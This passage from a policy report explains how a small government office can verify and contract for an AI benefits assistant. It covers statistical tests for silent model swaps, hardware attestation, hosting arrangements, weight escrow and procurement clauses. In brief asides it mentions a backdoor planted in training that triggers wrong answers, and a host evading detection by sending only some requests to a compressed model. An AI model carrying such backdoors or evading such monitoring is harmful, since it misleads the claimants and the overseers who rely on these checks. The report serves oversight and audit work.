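Repeating part of the acceptance test as a set of reference questions catches changes large enough to alter decisions but misses most others. When Cai and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-weight Llama model, its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 78.2 to 77.8 percent. Asking the model to identify itself is also unreliable, because a hidden instruction can make it give another name. If a compressed model gets the same housing claims right, the office has overpaid but claimants are no worse off. However, the model may make mistakes on rare cases that the reference questions don't cover.

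Statistical comparison can pick up smaller changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of replies to the same prompts. One pile comes from the service today. The other comes from a genuine copy of the model or, for a closed model, from the same service at an earlier date. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, each pile holds 250. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The test then calculates:

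similarity within the first pile + similarity within the second pile − 2 × similarity between the piles

Suppose two replies from the same pile match in 12 positions on average, but two replies from different piles match in only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model were unchanged, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, a program can shuffle all the replies into two random piles a thousand times and count how often the result is that large.

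The test had a median 77.4 percent chance of catching a compressed or watermarked model, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues ran it on 31 services selling access to Meta's open-weight Llama models, at less than a dollar each. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A wrongly configured server would also fail the test, so the result doesn't show that the eleven services were cheating.

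A daily test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. If the office acts only when an immediate second check agrees, it can expect to act on about one of them. A host that tries to hide its use of the compressed model is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that if the host sends only one request in five to that model, the test flags it about as often as it would flag an honest host.

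The two papers by Chauvin's group describe cheaper and more sensitive ways to monitor models. The 2025 method sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary between requests, so the method compares averages. It needs grey-box access, and only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities.

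The 2026 method needs only text. With its randomness setting at zero, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation determine which one appears. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

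The method finds five such prompts, samples each 50 times, and later checks each three times. If two tokens are still tied, the chance that all three replies to one prompt begin the same way is one in four. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is about one in a thousand.

| Method | What the buyer needs | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing piles of replies | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
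| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Tracking probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text, and control of the randomness setting | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are calculated at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper, which used a somewhat different set of models. Gao and colleagues' method looks weaker here than in their own trial because many of the changes were far smaller than a swap of models, some as small as a single step of retraining. All the test models were small, with at most 9 billion weights.

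Both groups of researchers then monitored commercial services. In the 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 of them every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were on OpenAI's own service, but one of the suspected changes was in GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Thirty-four of the 37 were in open-weight models, so renting an open model from a host doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same. When the researchers asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

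The border-input method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, where the company reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. The services were mostly low-priced, so the figures are weak evidence about how often the most expensive closed models change.

The benefits office's main difficulty is that its staff see only the assistant's screen. They can't change the randomness setting, and the product company's instructions and documents shape every reply. The office could run the checks through its own account with the model's host, but the results would apply only to that account, which may not use the same version as the assistant. It would be better for the product company to run the checks on its own connection and send the office the results. An alarm shows only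 that something changed, so the office would then rerun its 300 cases and ask the supplier for an explanation.

### Attestation

A host can also offer evidence from the hardware through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what software it is running and the customer checks the signature remotely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

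During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key and a certificate that links the chip to Nvidia. When the machine starts, the GPU measures its own firmware (the software built into it), derives a signing key from the secret key and the measurements, and uses it to sign a report. The customer's program checks the certificates up to Nvidia's own, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with reference values. If any check fails, the customer sends no data.

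The GPU's report identifies the chip, its firmware and its driver, but not the AI model. To identify the model, the customer needs a second report, from the machine's main processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software in this way, includes everything from the firmware to the deployed application in one digest. A digest is a short string computed from one or more files, and changing even one digit in them produces a different string. The digest covers what the machine loaded at launch, so if the application fetches the weights afterwards, the host has to make sure the application checks the weights' digest too.

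Suppose the host does this for the benefits assistant. The office records the digest on the day of the acceptance test, and an ordinary programmer writes a script that checks it every morning. As long as the digest matches, the office knows that the assistant is still using the same file, even though nobody there can read it. This is a stronger guarantee than any comparison of replies, because a host can't evade it by recognising test questions or by substituting the model only some of the time.

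The digest shows that the file is the same, but not what is in it. British inspectors of Huawei's telecom equipment also needed to know that the software in use matched the software they had read, which is called binary equivalence. An auditor of an open-weight model can check this by computing the digest from the published file, but with a closed model only the developer can. The office must also trust the chip's manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes cloud versions as essentially joint products of hardware companies and cloud operators, so an office that uses one must trust the cloud operator too.

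Speed is no longer a good reason for a host to refuse attestation. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3 percent in total output on a server handling 64 requests at once, and the survey reports a loss of under 7 percent for a small Llama model and almost none for a large one. But the host still has to offer attestation, and a small customer can't force it to.

### What each kind of hosting changes

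The office can choose among five arrangements, each of which gives it control over more of the system.

| Hosting | What the buyer can see | What it can freeze | Who can switch it off | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign public cloud | Its own questions and the replies | A pinned version, while the supplier offers it | Buyer, supplier, host and their governments | Weights, servers, copies of data |
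| Local region of a foreign cloud | The same, and the promised location of the data | The same | The same | The same |
| Separately operated "sovereign" cloud | Also the operator's access records, if the contract allows | Updates, if the operator may refuse them | Buyer and operator; the supplier by ending licences or support | Weights and the supplier's code |
| Disconnected appliance with a closed model | Also all network traffic, and who enters the room | The whole system, until someone installs an update | Buyer; perhaps the supplier, through keys or licences | Weights and training |
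| Open weights on the state's machines | The weights and every internal signal | Everything, for as long as the hardware lasts | Buyer | Training data, and what most of the weights do |

With a foreign public cloud, the office can stop sending questions at any time, but it can't confirm that the host has deleted the ones it already sent. Other parties can also end the service, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

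A local region is a set of data centres that a foreign cloud company runs inside the country or, for a very small state, more often in a neighbouring one. It helps with laws that require data to stay within a border, provided the contract covers where each question is processed as well as where data is stored. But the same company still controls the machines, and its home government can give it the same orders. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even when it is stored abroad.

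In a "sovereign" cloud, a separate organisation, usually a local company, runs the foreign supplier's technology. Its staff hold the passwords, and it may hold the encryption keys. The supplier then has no routine access to claimants' messages, and an order from its government has to pass through a company that answers to local courts. A lawyer and a competent IT manager can check how much this helps. They should ask whether the supplier's engineers can log in to fix faults, whether the operator can examine or delay an update, and how long the service would keep running if the supplier stopped sending updates. If the engineers can log in, the operator can't examine or delay updates, and the service would run for only two weeks without new ones, the arrangement has changed little.

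The Swiss army judged a foreign product largely on questions of this kind. The American company Palantir sells armies, police forces and businesses software that combines separate databases. In June 2024 one of its executives pitched its products to the head of the Swiss army, whose staff then wrote a report of about 20 pages. *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes the report, which the magazine Republik obtained. The staff found the software impressive but warned of dependence on an American supplier and of losing control over data. They could not establish who would have access to the data the army shared, and thought the US government and its intelligence services might be able to see it. They recommended looking for alternatives.

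Palantir maintains that such a leak is technically impossible. Switzerland's defence ministry called the wording a precautionary weighing of risk, which is fair, since nothing in Republik's account suggests that the staff had found data leaking. Palantir later went to court to make the magazine print its replies, and a Zurich court rejected 22 of its 23 requests, according to Swissinfo's *Palantir loses legal challenge against Swiss investigative magazine*. The ruling concerned the right of reply and did not settle whether American agencies could read the data.

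Switzerland's main objections concerned where the supplier is based, who could reach the data, and how dependent the army would become. Its wealth and its defence ministry's cryptographers made it easier to turn down impressive software, but the benefits office can ask about the same three things without anyone who understands machine learning.

### A closed model on a disconnected machine

If a government is worried about where its data could flow, the most direct remedy is to disconnect the system from outside networks. Google sells its closed Gemini models in this form through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on customers' premises. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that the disconnected, or "air-gapped", version went on general sale in August 2025. A buyer that prefers another company's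 closed model would have to ask that company what it offers.

Google also sells a connected version, which is easy to confuse with the disconnected one. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the connected version as Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre. For an audit, this is closer to a local cloud region than to a disconnected machine, because Google still manages the hardware over a network.

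Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the product, says the disconnected version runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies. Customers can start with a single appliance or as few as four racks of equipment, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google, a partner company or both can operate it. A smaller option, a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs, followed in April 2026. The buyer can put it in its own building or in the data centres of Cirrascale, a cloud company, according to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). General release was due in June or July.

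The office should get separate prices for the machine, the model licence and the people who will run the system, because a low price for one can hide a high price for another. The contract should also specify the exact model, since "Gemini" refers to a whole family of models.

Disconnecting the machine from outside networks addresses several of the office's five risks. Claimants' messages can't leave over a network connection, the supplier can't replace the model overnight, and an order like that of June 2026 would not by itself stop a machine that was already running. The acceptance test also becomes more valuable, because the machine that passed it is the one that will answer claimants, and the supplier can't route test questions to a better model elsewhere.

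However, the ministry can't read the model's weights. The appliance uses confidential computing, the same technology that makes attestation possible. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that it encrypts the prompts, replies and weights while the machine is using them, so that the host's own operating system can't read them. In a public cloud, this protects the customer from whoever runs the machine. Here the ministry runs the machine, so the encryption protects Google's weights from the ministry. An auditor on site therefore has the same black-box access as one using the service remotely. A backdoor planted during training could not send files abroad, but it could still make the assistant give wrong answers when the trigger appeared.

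The supplier may also keep the ability to shut the model off. According to a VentureBeat headline, Gemini will "vanish when you pull the plug", which helps protect it from theft. But the office needs to know how the model comes back after a power cut. If restarting it requires a key that only Google or its partner can issue, or if the licence expires unless someone renews it, the office could still lose the service. The office can find out before paying by having the supplier cut the power and restart the machine while its staff watch.

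If engineers from Google or a partner visit to install updates and repair faults, they could also carry data out or bring a new model in. The office can log every visit, have someone accompany the engineers, and rerun its test cases afterwards. It must also decide how often to accept updates, because a model that is never updated keeps its faults as well as its good behaviour, and postponing an update may leave a known security hole open.

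### Open weights on the state's own machines

An office that downloads an open-weight model has its own copy of the file. It can compute the digest, keep a copy in a safe and run the same model for as long as it has suitable hardware. The developer can't withdraw or change that copy. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral publish such models, as do several Chinese companies, so governments aren't limited to choosing between an American service and a Chinese download.

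The file also gives any examiner white-box access without the supplier's permission. In lie-detection experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho, access to even one hidden layer helped a lot, and open weights give the examiner every layer. A university abroad can study exactly the same model and send back its findings, as long as the digests match. Examiners can also retrain a copy, which few sellers of a closed model would allow.

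Having the model's weights doesn't mean understanding them. Nobody can certify from the weights alone that a model has no backdoor, and a ministry without machine-learning staff can't even try. Without the training data, the ministry may also not know what the model learned from, or what someone planted in that data.

The office will also make its own mistakes. A model's replies depend on the software that runs it, how much it is compressed and a dozen settings. Eleven of 31 commercial Llama services failed Gao and colleagues' test, even though their providers run models as a business. A ministry with two IT staff should therefore expect to get something wrong. It can check its setup with the same test, comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy run elsewhere.

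Doubts about origin are strongest for Chinese models. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of their use in the United States. It concludes that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because of their cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees add that as the models become more capable, their behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

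*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as users of Chinese models. The benefits office could easily be in the same position as these companies' customers, because its product company may have built the assistant on a Chinese model without mentioning it. The office should therefore ask for the name and digest of every model in the product.

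The committees compare these models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small and rural American carriers kept buying it after an official warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. The committees expect that removing Chinese models later would likewise take years and cost billions. The comparison holds for a model that hundreds of other programs depend on, but it is weaker for one assistant in one office, where the staff would load another file, adjust the instructions and repeat the acceptance test.

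The committees also have a national interest in the answer, since their first recommendation is to build an American alternative. A buyer in a third country can fairly accept the investigation's point about hidden behaviour, but it applies to weights from any country, so the buyer has to ask the same questions about American models. Running a Chinese model offline would keep claimants' data away from China, but it would not remove any political slant in the weights.

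Even if the state never inspects the model, somebody has to keep the machine running, and with an open model there may be no supplier to call. A week has 168 hours, so a service that must work day and night needs at least five people on a rota to cover holidays and illness. Two people could run an assistant that caseworkers use only in office hours, provided each can install security fixes, restore a backup and replace a failed part while the other is away. Neither needs to be an AI researcher, but a small ministry may find it hard to keep even two good system administrators on civil-service salaries.

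## What does escrow protect, and does it help an audit?

Running a closed model on a disconnected machine stops the supplier from changing it overnight, but the benefits office still can't read the weights. And if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product, nobody can repair it. Software buyers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. The supplier deposits the materials behind its product with a neutral holder, who gives them to the customer only if agreed events occur. In 2010 India tried to use escrow for inspection as well.

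### How ordinary software escrow works

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and another program turns it into the executable file that the customer runs. Most customers receive only the executable, which they can't easily repair, so they depend on the supplier for every correction.

An escrow agreement has three parties: the supplier, the customer and the holder. Escode, a company that acts as a holder, describes the usual arrangement in *Software Escrow*. The supplier deposits a copy of the source code and related materials at regular intervals. If a release event occurs, the holder gives the deposit to the customer, who can maintain the software or hire another company to do so. The supplier normally keeps ownership of the code throughout.

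An escrow agent usually releases the deposited material if the supplier becomes insolvent, stops supporting the product, or seriously breaches the contract. Escode's *Release Conditions Management* advises the parties to settle notice periods and access rights before their relationship breaks down. A supplier in trouble may well deny that it has stopped supporting the product, and the customer could spend months arguing while its system fails.

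A deposit can also be useless because it is out of date or missing a file. Escode's *Depositing Documentation* lists two thorough checks. In one, Escode confirms that the whole system can be rebuilt in the supplier's own setup. In the other, Escode rebuilds it independently. The independent rebuild is the better test, because the supplier's machines may contain a tool or password that nobody put in the deposit.

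India's Department of Telecommunications' *A Template of the Agreement Between Telecom Service Provider and the Vendor* (2010) has an unusually detailed checklist for deposits. It covers seven points:

- the supplier's right to hand over the code
- the design of the code
- its completeness and quality
- the tools needed to turn it into a working program
- proof that it produces the expected executable
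- test cases
- the maintenance process

The proof about the executable would establish binary equivalence. The deposit also had to be good enough for a "reasonably skilled programmer" to maintain the product without help.

These checks show that the deposit would work, but not whether the program treats claimants correctly or contains a backdoor. Under the usual release events, the customer can't open the deposit while the supplier is solvent and responsive, which is when an office would normally want an audit. Escrow therefore helps an audit only if the agreement makes inspection a release event. A milder version lets a named examiner read the files on the holder's premises, much as the Philippines keeps voting-machine source code at its central bank. Suppliers may accept this more readily because the files never leave the building.

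### What would a model deposit contain?

Weights have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the program that did the training, but retraining would be enormously expensive and would produce a somewhat different model, so a holder can't realistically check where the weights came from by rebuilding them. The holder can still check that the deposit matches the service the customer uses by loading it on a clean machine, sending it the office's 300 test cases, and comparing its replies with the live assistant's.

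For the benefits assistant, a usable deposit would have at least six parts.

| Part of the deposit | Why the office needs it | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Without them there is no model to run | Model developer |
| Serving software | It loads the weights onto the GPUs and converts text into tokens and back | Developer or cloud host |
| Safety filters | Without them the assistant may give replies that the live service would have blocked | Developer and product company |
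| Configuration | The standing instructions, searchable documents and settings shape every reply | Product company |
| Documentation | It covers installation, known faults, test results and what the developer will disclose about training | Developer and product company |
| Update history | It shows which version was running on a given day | Every company in the chain |

The reseller, which holds the office's contract, may have none of these. The product company can deposit its own work but not the developer's weights, because it has never had them. The developer would also have to sign for the deposit to be complete.

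After a release, the office would still need somewhere to run the model. Developers of closed models seldom publish the size of their models, but one with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. The office would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Unless the office had arranged to rent them in advance, its service could be down for weeks even though it had the weights. It would also need the same staff to run and examine the model as it would for an open-weight model, and the developer would no longer supply security fixes.

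A deposit could, however, support a simpler kind of audit. Suppose a widow appeals in 2029 against a refusal that the assistant drafted in 2026. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model. If the holder has kept that version with its instructions and documents, an examiner can run her case through it again, then change one detail at a time to see what caused the refusal. This takes knowledge of housing rules but no machine-learning expertise. The escrow agreement would have to let the holder run old versions at the request of a court or the national audit office.

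The holder could also compute a digest of each deposited version. If the live service offers attestation, the office can compare the attested digest with the holder's to confirm that the model in use is the one deposited.

### Who offers it, and why would a supplier agree?

Several escrow companies now advertise that they store AI systems. Escode's *What is Software Escrow* defines "AI escrow" as covering the weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) needed to rebuild a system. EscrowTech's *Technology Escrow Services* lists AI assets among the things the company will store. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, AI escrow contracts need more careful drafting than usual because standard agreements don't typically address weights, training data or collections of prompts.

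An escrow company's offer to store weights doesn't show that a developer has agreed to deposit them. In an earlier version of *AI escrow*, Codekeeper offered to hold customers' "model versions, weights, training data, and credentials", and displayed the logos of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta below the offer. Codekeeper now describes the service mainly as a way to recover the prompts, agents and workflows a company has built around a model. It copies them daily and checks them monthly, and after Codekeeper releases them, the customer can use them with the same model or another.

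This more limited service would help if the product company failed. Codekeeper gives the example of Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5 billion, which entered insolvency in May 2025 and left customers to work out how to keep their apps running. But the office would still need a model to run the recovered instructions on.

There appears to be no public example of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google placing the weights of a leading closed model in escrow for a customer. Weights are riskier to deposit than most source code. Someone who stole a telephone exchange's code would still have to manufacture exchanges and find buyers, while someone who stole a model's weights could rent GPUs and sell access to the model within days. Each deposit gives the developer another copy to protect, and a small state's fee is unlikely to cover that risk.

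The developer also has to obey its own government. The US order of June 2026 would presumably have made it unlawful to release the weights of the two suspended Anthropic models to a foreign ministry. Ordinary release events also wouldn't have applied, since Anthropic was solvent and still in business. A state that wants protection from such an order would need a separate release event for it and an escrow holder outside the reach of US law, and the developer would have even more reason to refuse to agree to these terms.

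The US government's proposed purchasing terms don't give it the weights either. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for federal agencies, and under its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* the contractor keeps ownership of its base models. The government gets a licence to use the system through agreed methods for the length of the contract. ACT (2026), a technology trade association, thanked GSA for clarifying in a later draft that companies keep the intellectual property in weights they developed independently. These terms don't rule out escrow, because a company can still own weights it places in escrow, but they suggest that a small customer's request for it would be unusual.

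A developer might be more willing to deposit an older model that it plans to retire, or to make a deposit that examiners could use only on the escrow holder's premises. If a product is built on an open-weight model, the model's developer doesn't need to agree, because only the product company's own work has to be deposited.

### India's telecom rules of 2010

India made the best-documented attempt to use escrow for inspection. Foreign companies were building almost all of its telephone network, and officials feared infiltration, particularly from China. From December 2009, operators needed security clearance for equipment orders. By the following summer, orders worth between $1 billion and $5 billion were waiting for clearance, according to industry estimates in *Tough Indian telecom rules spark foreign backlash* (Kinetz, 2010).

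On 28 July 2010 the Department of Telecommunications amended the operators' licences and issued a contract for them to sign with their suppliers. At an operator's request, a supplier had to deposit its source code, design documents and programmers' notes, and keep them up to date at its own expense. A government office would create a pair of encryption keys, one to lock the deposit and one to open it. A separate agency would hold the locked deposit, and the government office would keep the key that opened it.

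Some release events were ordinary, such as a supplier going out of business or failing to support its software. But the contract also let experts chosen by the government inspect the deposit for security hazards "at any time", and the department could order a release whenever it was "satisfied about need and requirement of such release". A department spokesman, Satyendra Prakash, told Kinetz that the government would look at source code only after a security breach, but the contract contained no such limit.

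The penalties were also severe. If a security breach was discovered, the operator could owe 500 million rupees (about $10.8 million) plus the full value of the contract, and the government could blacklist the supplier.

Eleven US trade groups asked Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, to get the rules suspended, and warned that other governments might copy them. Twenty groups from the United States, Europe and Japan called the rules "a nonstarter". The Indian news agency PTI (2010) reported that the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson had asked the government to delete the escrow clause. Ericsson argued that escrow was unnecessary once a reputable agency had certified a product. The Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates called some of the release events "draconian" because the department could obtain the code at its discretion. The firm proposed escrow with defined release events, such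 as a grave and imminent threat to national security.

An industry source also raised a practical objection in Inside U.S. Trade's *India Scraps Telecom Rules Opposed By U.S., But Some Questions Remain* (2011). Equipment contains parts and software that its maker licenses from other companies, and those licences may forbid the maker to hand over the code. The product company behind the benefits assistant would be in much the same position with the developer's weights.

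Some suppliers were more willing to comply. *India allows telecom imports after 8-month ban* (Kinetz, 2010) cites two unnamed executives who said that the Chinese company ZTE had agreed to the rules, including the handover of source code. US trade groups worried that Chinese companies would hand over their code more readily than Western companies and so push the Western companies out of the market. The rules could therefore have helped the Chinese suppliers that many believed they targeted. A supplier's willingness to deposit its code is thus weak evidence that the code is safe, especially if the buyer has nobody to read it.

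The prime minister's office then told officials to look for alternatives to escrow, according to Kelley Drye's *India's New Telecom Regulations*. Meanwhile, operators could choose between the escrow terms and an earlier system in which suppliers certified their own equipment. The state-owned operator BSNL chose escrow for a $450 million tender. Fierce Network's *Ericsson racks up pressure on BSNL* reports that Ericsson withdrew and complained to India's anti-corruption commission. Nokia Siemens Networks said the requirement wasn't "feasible to implement" but bid anyway, according to Mobile World Live's *NSN says India's gear terms not feasible*. TraderPlanet reported that Alcatel-Lucent, Huawei and ZTE also bid, and that all four bidders had complied with the source-code requirement.

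It is unclear how much code, if any, reached a holder, and Inside U.S. Trade later reported that India never implemented the policy. In December 2010 a junior minister, Sachin Pilot, told parliament that the government knew of no case of imported equipment containing malicious software (Lok Sabha's *Purchase of Telecom Equipment* (2010)). His answer is less reassuring because the government had not been reading the code.

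In April 2011 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) cited the rules as a trade barrier, and on 31 May India replaced them. USTR's later report *India* said the rules had "effectively halted billions of dollars worth of trade" and seemed unlikely to make networks safer. An industry source told Inside U.S. Trade that lost contracts may have been the most compelling reason for the reversal, although foreign pressure also played a part. The source's side had opposed the rules, but the stalled orders support this explanation.

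The Department of Telecommunications' *Amendment to the Unified Access Service License Agreement for security related concerns* (2011) turned the contract template into suggestions that operators could change or ignore, though the government reserved the right to make them compulsory later. Operators had to have their networks audited every year. Their contracts had to let the government inspect a supplier's software, factories and supply chain, with up to two visits per purchase order. From April 2013 only laboratories in India could certify equipment.

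India had given up compulsory escrow but kept the right to visit and test. Nishith Desai Associates doubted that India could enforce inspections of factories abroad. The argument over source code has also returned. Under a scheme India announced in 2020, telecom equipment makers must submit source code to test laboratories, and Das Gupta reports that a European Union delegation raised concerns about it during trade talks.

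### What could a smaller state expect?

In March 2010 India had 621 million telephone subscribers, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Ericsson still refused the escrow terms, and the government dropped them within about ten months. A country of half a million people has little chance of imposing a similar rule on AI developers, because they could ignore it and lose a negligible share of their sales.

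BSNL's tender is a more hopeful precedent, because it set a condition in a single contract and still drew four bidders. But the contract was worth $450 million, and at least one of the four had asked for easier terms. A small office would do better to set a less demanding condition and approach a smaller company.

*Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) reports that a 2019 Indonesian regulation requires only suppliers of customised public-sector software to provide the source code or place it in escrow. The benefits office could ask its product company for a similar deposit containing the assistant's program, standing instructions, document index, settings, test records and update history. An ordinary programmer could check the deposit by rebuilding the assistant with another model and running the acceptance test.

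The agreement should let an auditor chosen by the office examine these files while the supplier is still in business. The auditor could then find an outdated document or a badly worded instruction. For the developer's part of the system, the office could ask for a digest and a dated list of versions instead of the weights.

### Do trade agreements forbid it?

Many trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code as a condition for selling software in their country. Negotiators introduced these clauses to protect foreign companies' trade secrets. Mahusin and Prilliadi found that the clauses generally cover mass-market software but exclude software for critical infrastructure and software customised for government use.

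The agreements differ in what they allow regulators to do. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, lets a government require changes to source code but doesn't explicitly guarantee that it can see the code. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea allow access for investigations and court cases. Its agreement with the European Union also allows access before a product goes on sale. The British and Korean agreements also protect algorithms "expressed in that source code", while the CPTPP doesn't mention algorithms.

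The United States and Malaysia signed a text of this kind in October 2025, the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025). Article 3.4, which binds only Malaysia, forbids it to impose any condition "requiring U.S. persons to transfer or provide access to a particular technology", source code or "other proprietary knowledge" in return for doing business there. It also forbids Malaysia to enforce any such undertaking.

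The article does not "apply to government procurement", and it allows source-code terms in "commercially negotiated contracts". A benefits office could therefore require escrow in its own tender or negotiate it with a supplier without breaching the article. India's 2010 rule applied to purchases by private operators, so it would have been much harder to defend. India might have relied on an exception for access needed to keep critical infrastructure working.

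The Malaysian agreement may never take effect. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that Malaysia never ratified it. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to impose the tariffs the deal was based on. Malaysia's trade minister declared the agreement "null and void" the following month, but RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) reported that neither government had given formal written notice of termination. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that US officials had said they were confident such deals would remain valid. Other small states may still face similar wording in negotiations with Washington.

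Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, but the ban would probably cover them as "a particular technology" or "proprietary knowledge". The exception for regulators is narrower, since it lets them obtain only source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", for a specific investigation or court case. A developer could argue that its weights are neither. The procurement exception has no such limit, so a ministry that may need access to the weights has a stronger legal position if it writes that right into the purchase contract than if it leaves the matter to a regulator.

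## Which contract rights can a small buyer get and use?

Unless a law requires it, a supplier doesn't have to announce a model change, keep logs or answer an auditor's questions. The benefits office can write these duties into its purchase contract. They matter most for unannounced changes, misdirected data and a sudden cut-off, because an examination on signing day can't rule those out. A contract can't prevent them either, but it can require the supplier to give warning and to pay if it doesn't.

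The promises bind only the company that signs them, which for the benefits office is usually the reseller. The office therefore needs a flow-down clause, which requires the reseller to obtain the same promises from the product company, the cloud host and the model developer. If the developer refuses, the office at least learns before it pays which promises the reseller can't keep.

### Eight rights and the skills they require

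| Right | What the office can do with it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before model changes | Repeat its acceptance test before claimants meet the new version | Caseworkers |
| Permission to test and publish | Test at any time, and share the results with other governments | Caseworkers |
| Incident reports | Find the affected letters and correct them | A manager |
| Exit | Leave on fixed notice and take its files along | A purchasing officer and an IT manager |
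| Flow-down | Hold the reseller to promises about companies further up the chain | A lawyer |
| Data location | Refuse a host in a country it distrusts | A lawyer; an IT auditor to check compliance |
| Logs | Trace one letter back to the question, documents and model version behind it | An ordinary auditor; a data analyst to find patterns |
| Audit and access | Read change records, question staff, examine the model | An ordinary auditor for records and staff; a machine-learning specialist for the model |

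A buyer can use the first five rights without AI experts. Advance notice of changes is probably the most valuable, because the office then knows when to rerun a test it already has. A month's notice would give two caseworkers time to score the cases again. The contract should name the exact model version and require the vendor to keep the old one running during the notice period. It should also allow urgent security fixes without notice, provided the vendor reports them the same day.

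Incident reports are useful only if they are specific. If a report gives the dates, the model version and the kind of question affected, a clerk can find the affected letters and write to the claimants again. The office can't act on a message that "some users experienced degraded responses".

Using the rights to logs and data location takes some skill, though not in machine learning. A useful log entry includes the question, the reply, the time, the model version, the standing instructions and the documents that the assistant searched. It also includes a claimant's private details, so each extra copy of the logs adds to the risk of exposure. The office can limit that risk by storing the logs itself and having the companies delete theirs.

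Some audit rights are of little use to a buyer without specialists. The office might win the right to inspect the model's weights or the technical records of its training data, then never use it during the contract. A right to an explanation of each decision is somewhat more useful, because the product company can show which instructions and documents went into the widow's refusal letter. But nobody can yet reliably trace the refusal through the model's billions of weights. The office should therefore reserve the right to send any examiner it chooses, so that it can use these rights if it later finds a partner with the necessary expertise.

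### The EU's model clauses

The most widely discussed terms for buying AI come from a group of public buyers that the European Commission supports. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* contains a full version of the terms for high-risk systems, a light version for other systems and a commentary. All three are voluntary, and buyers outside the EU may copy them.

The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), has a strong audit article. The buyer may audit once a calendar year, and also for any "substantial modification" of the system. It may send an independent auditor. The supplier must provide all the information the buyer requires, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer then writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any problems. A supplier that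 misses the deadline is automatically in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions, so the supplier can't keep a bad report private.

The buyer pays its own auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, but owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. A dispute over the fee doesn't entitle the supplier to stop work.

The documentation terms suit an office without specialists fairly well. At delivery the supplier must hand over documents that let the buyer or a third party judge whether the system complies. They cover version history, any ready-made models from other companies, the origin of the training data, and accuracy for particular groups of people, and they include signed and dated test reports. An ordinary auditor could check whether the accuracy figures include the claimants' languages and whether anyone signed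 the reports.

The logging terms are weaker. The supplier must keep the logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. If an office leaves that option out of a three-year contract and wants a particular log before the contract ends, it may have to argue that it needs the log "to demonstrate compliance", its general ground for demanding information early.

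Two gaps matter more for the benefits office. First, the clauses don't require notice before a model change. A modification counts as substantial only if it affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. Changes that the supplier planned for in its initial assessment are largely exempt. A product company could list "periodic model upgrades" in that assessment and then replace the model without triggering a new audit. Second, the clauses contain no general flow-down term. If the reseller signs them unchanged, the auditor can inspect the reseller's premises, which contain little relevant to the audit.

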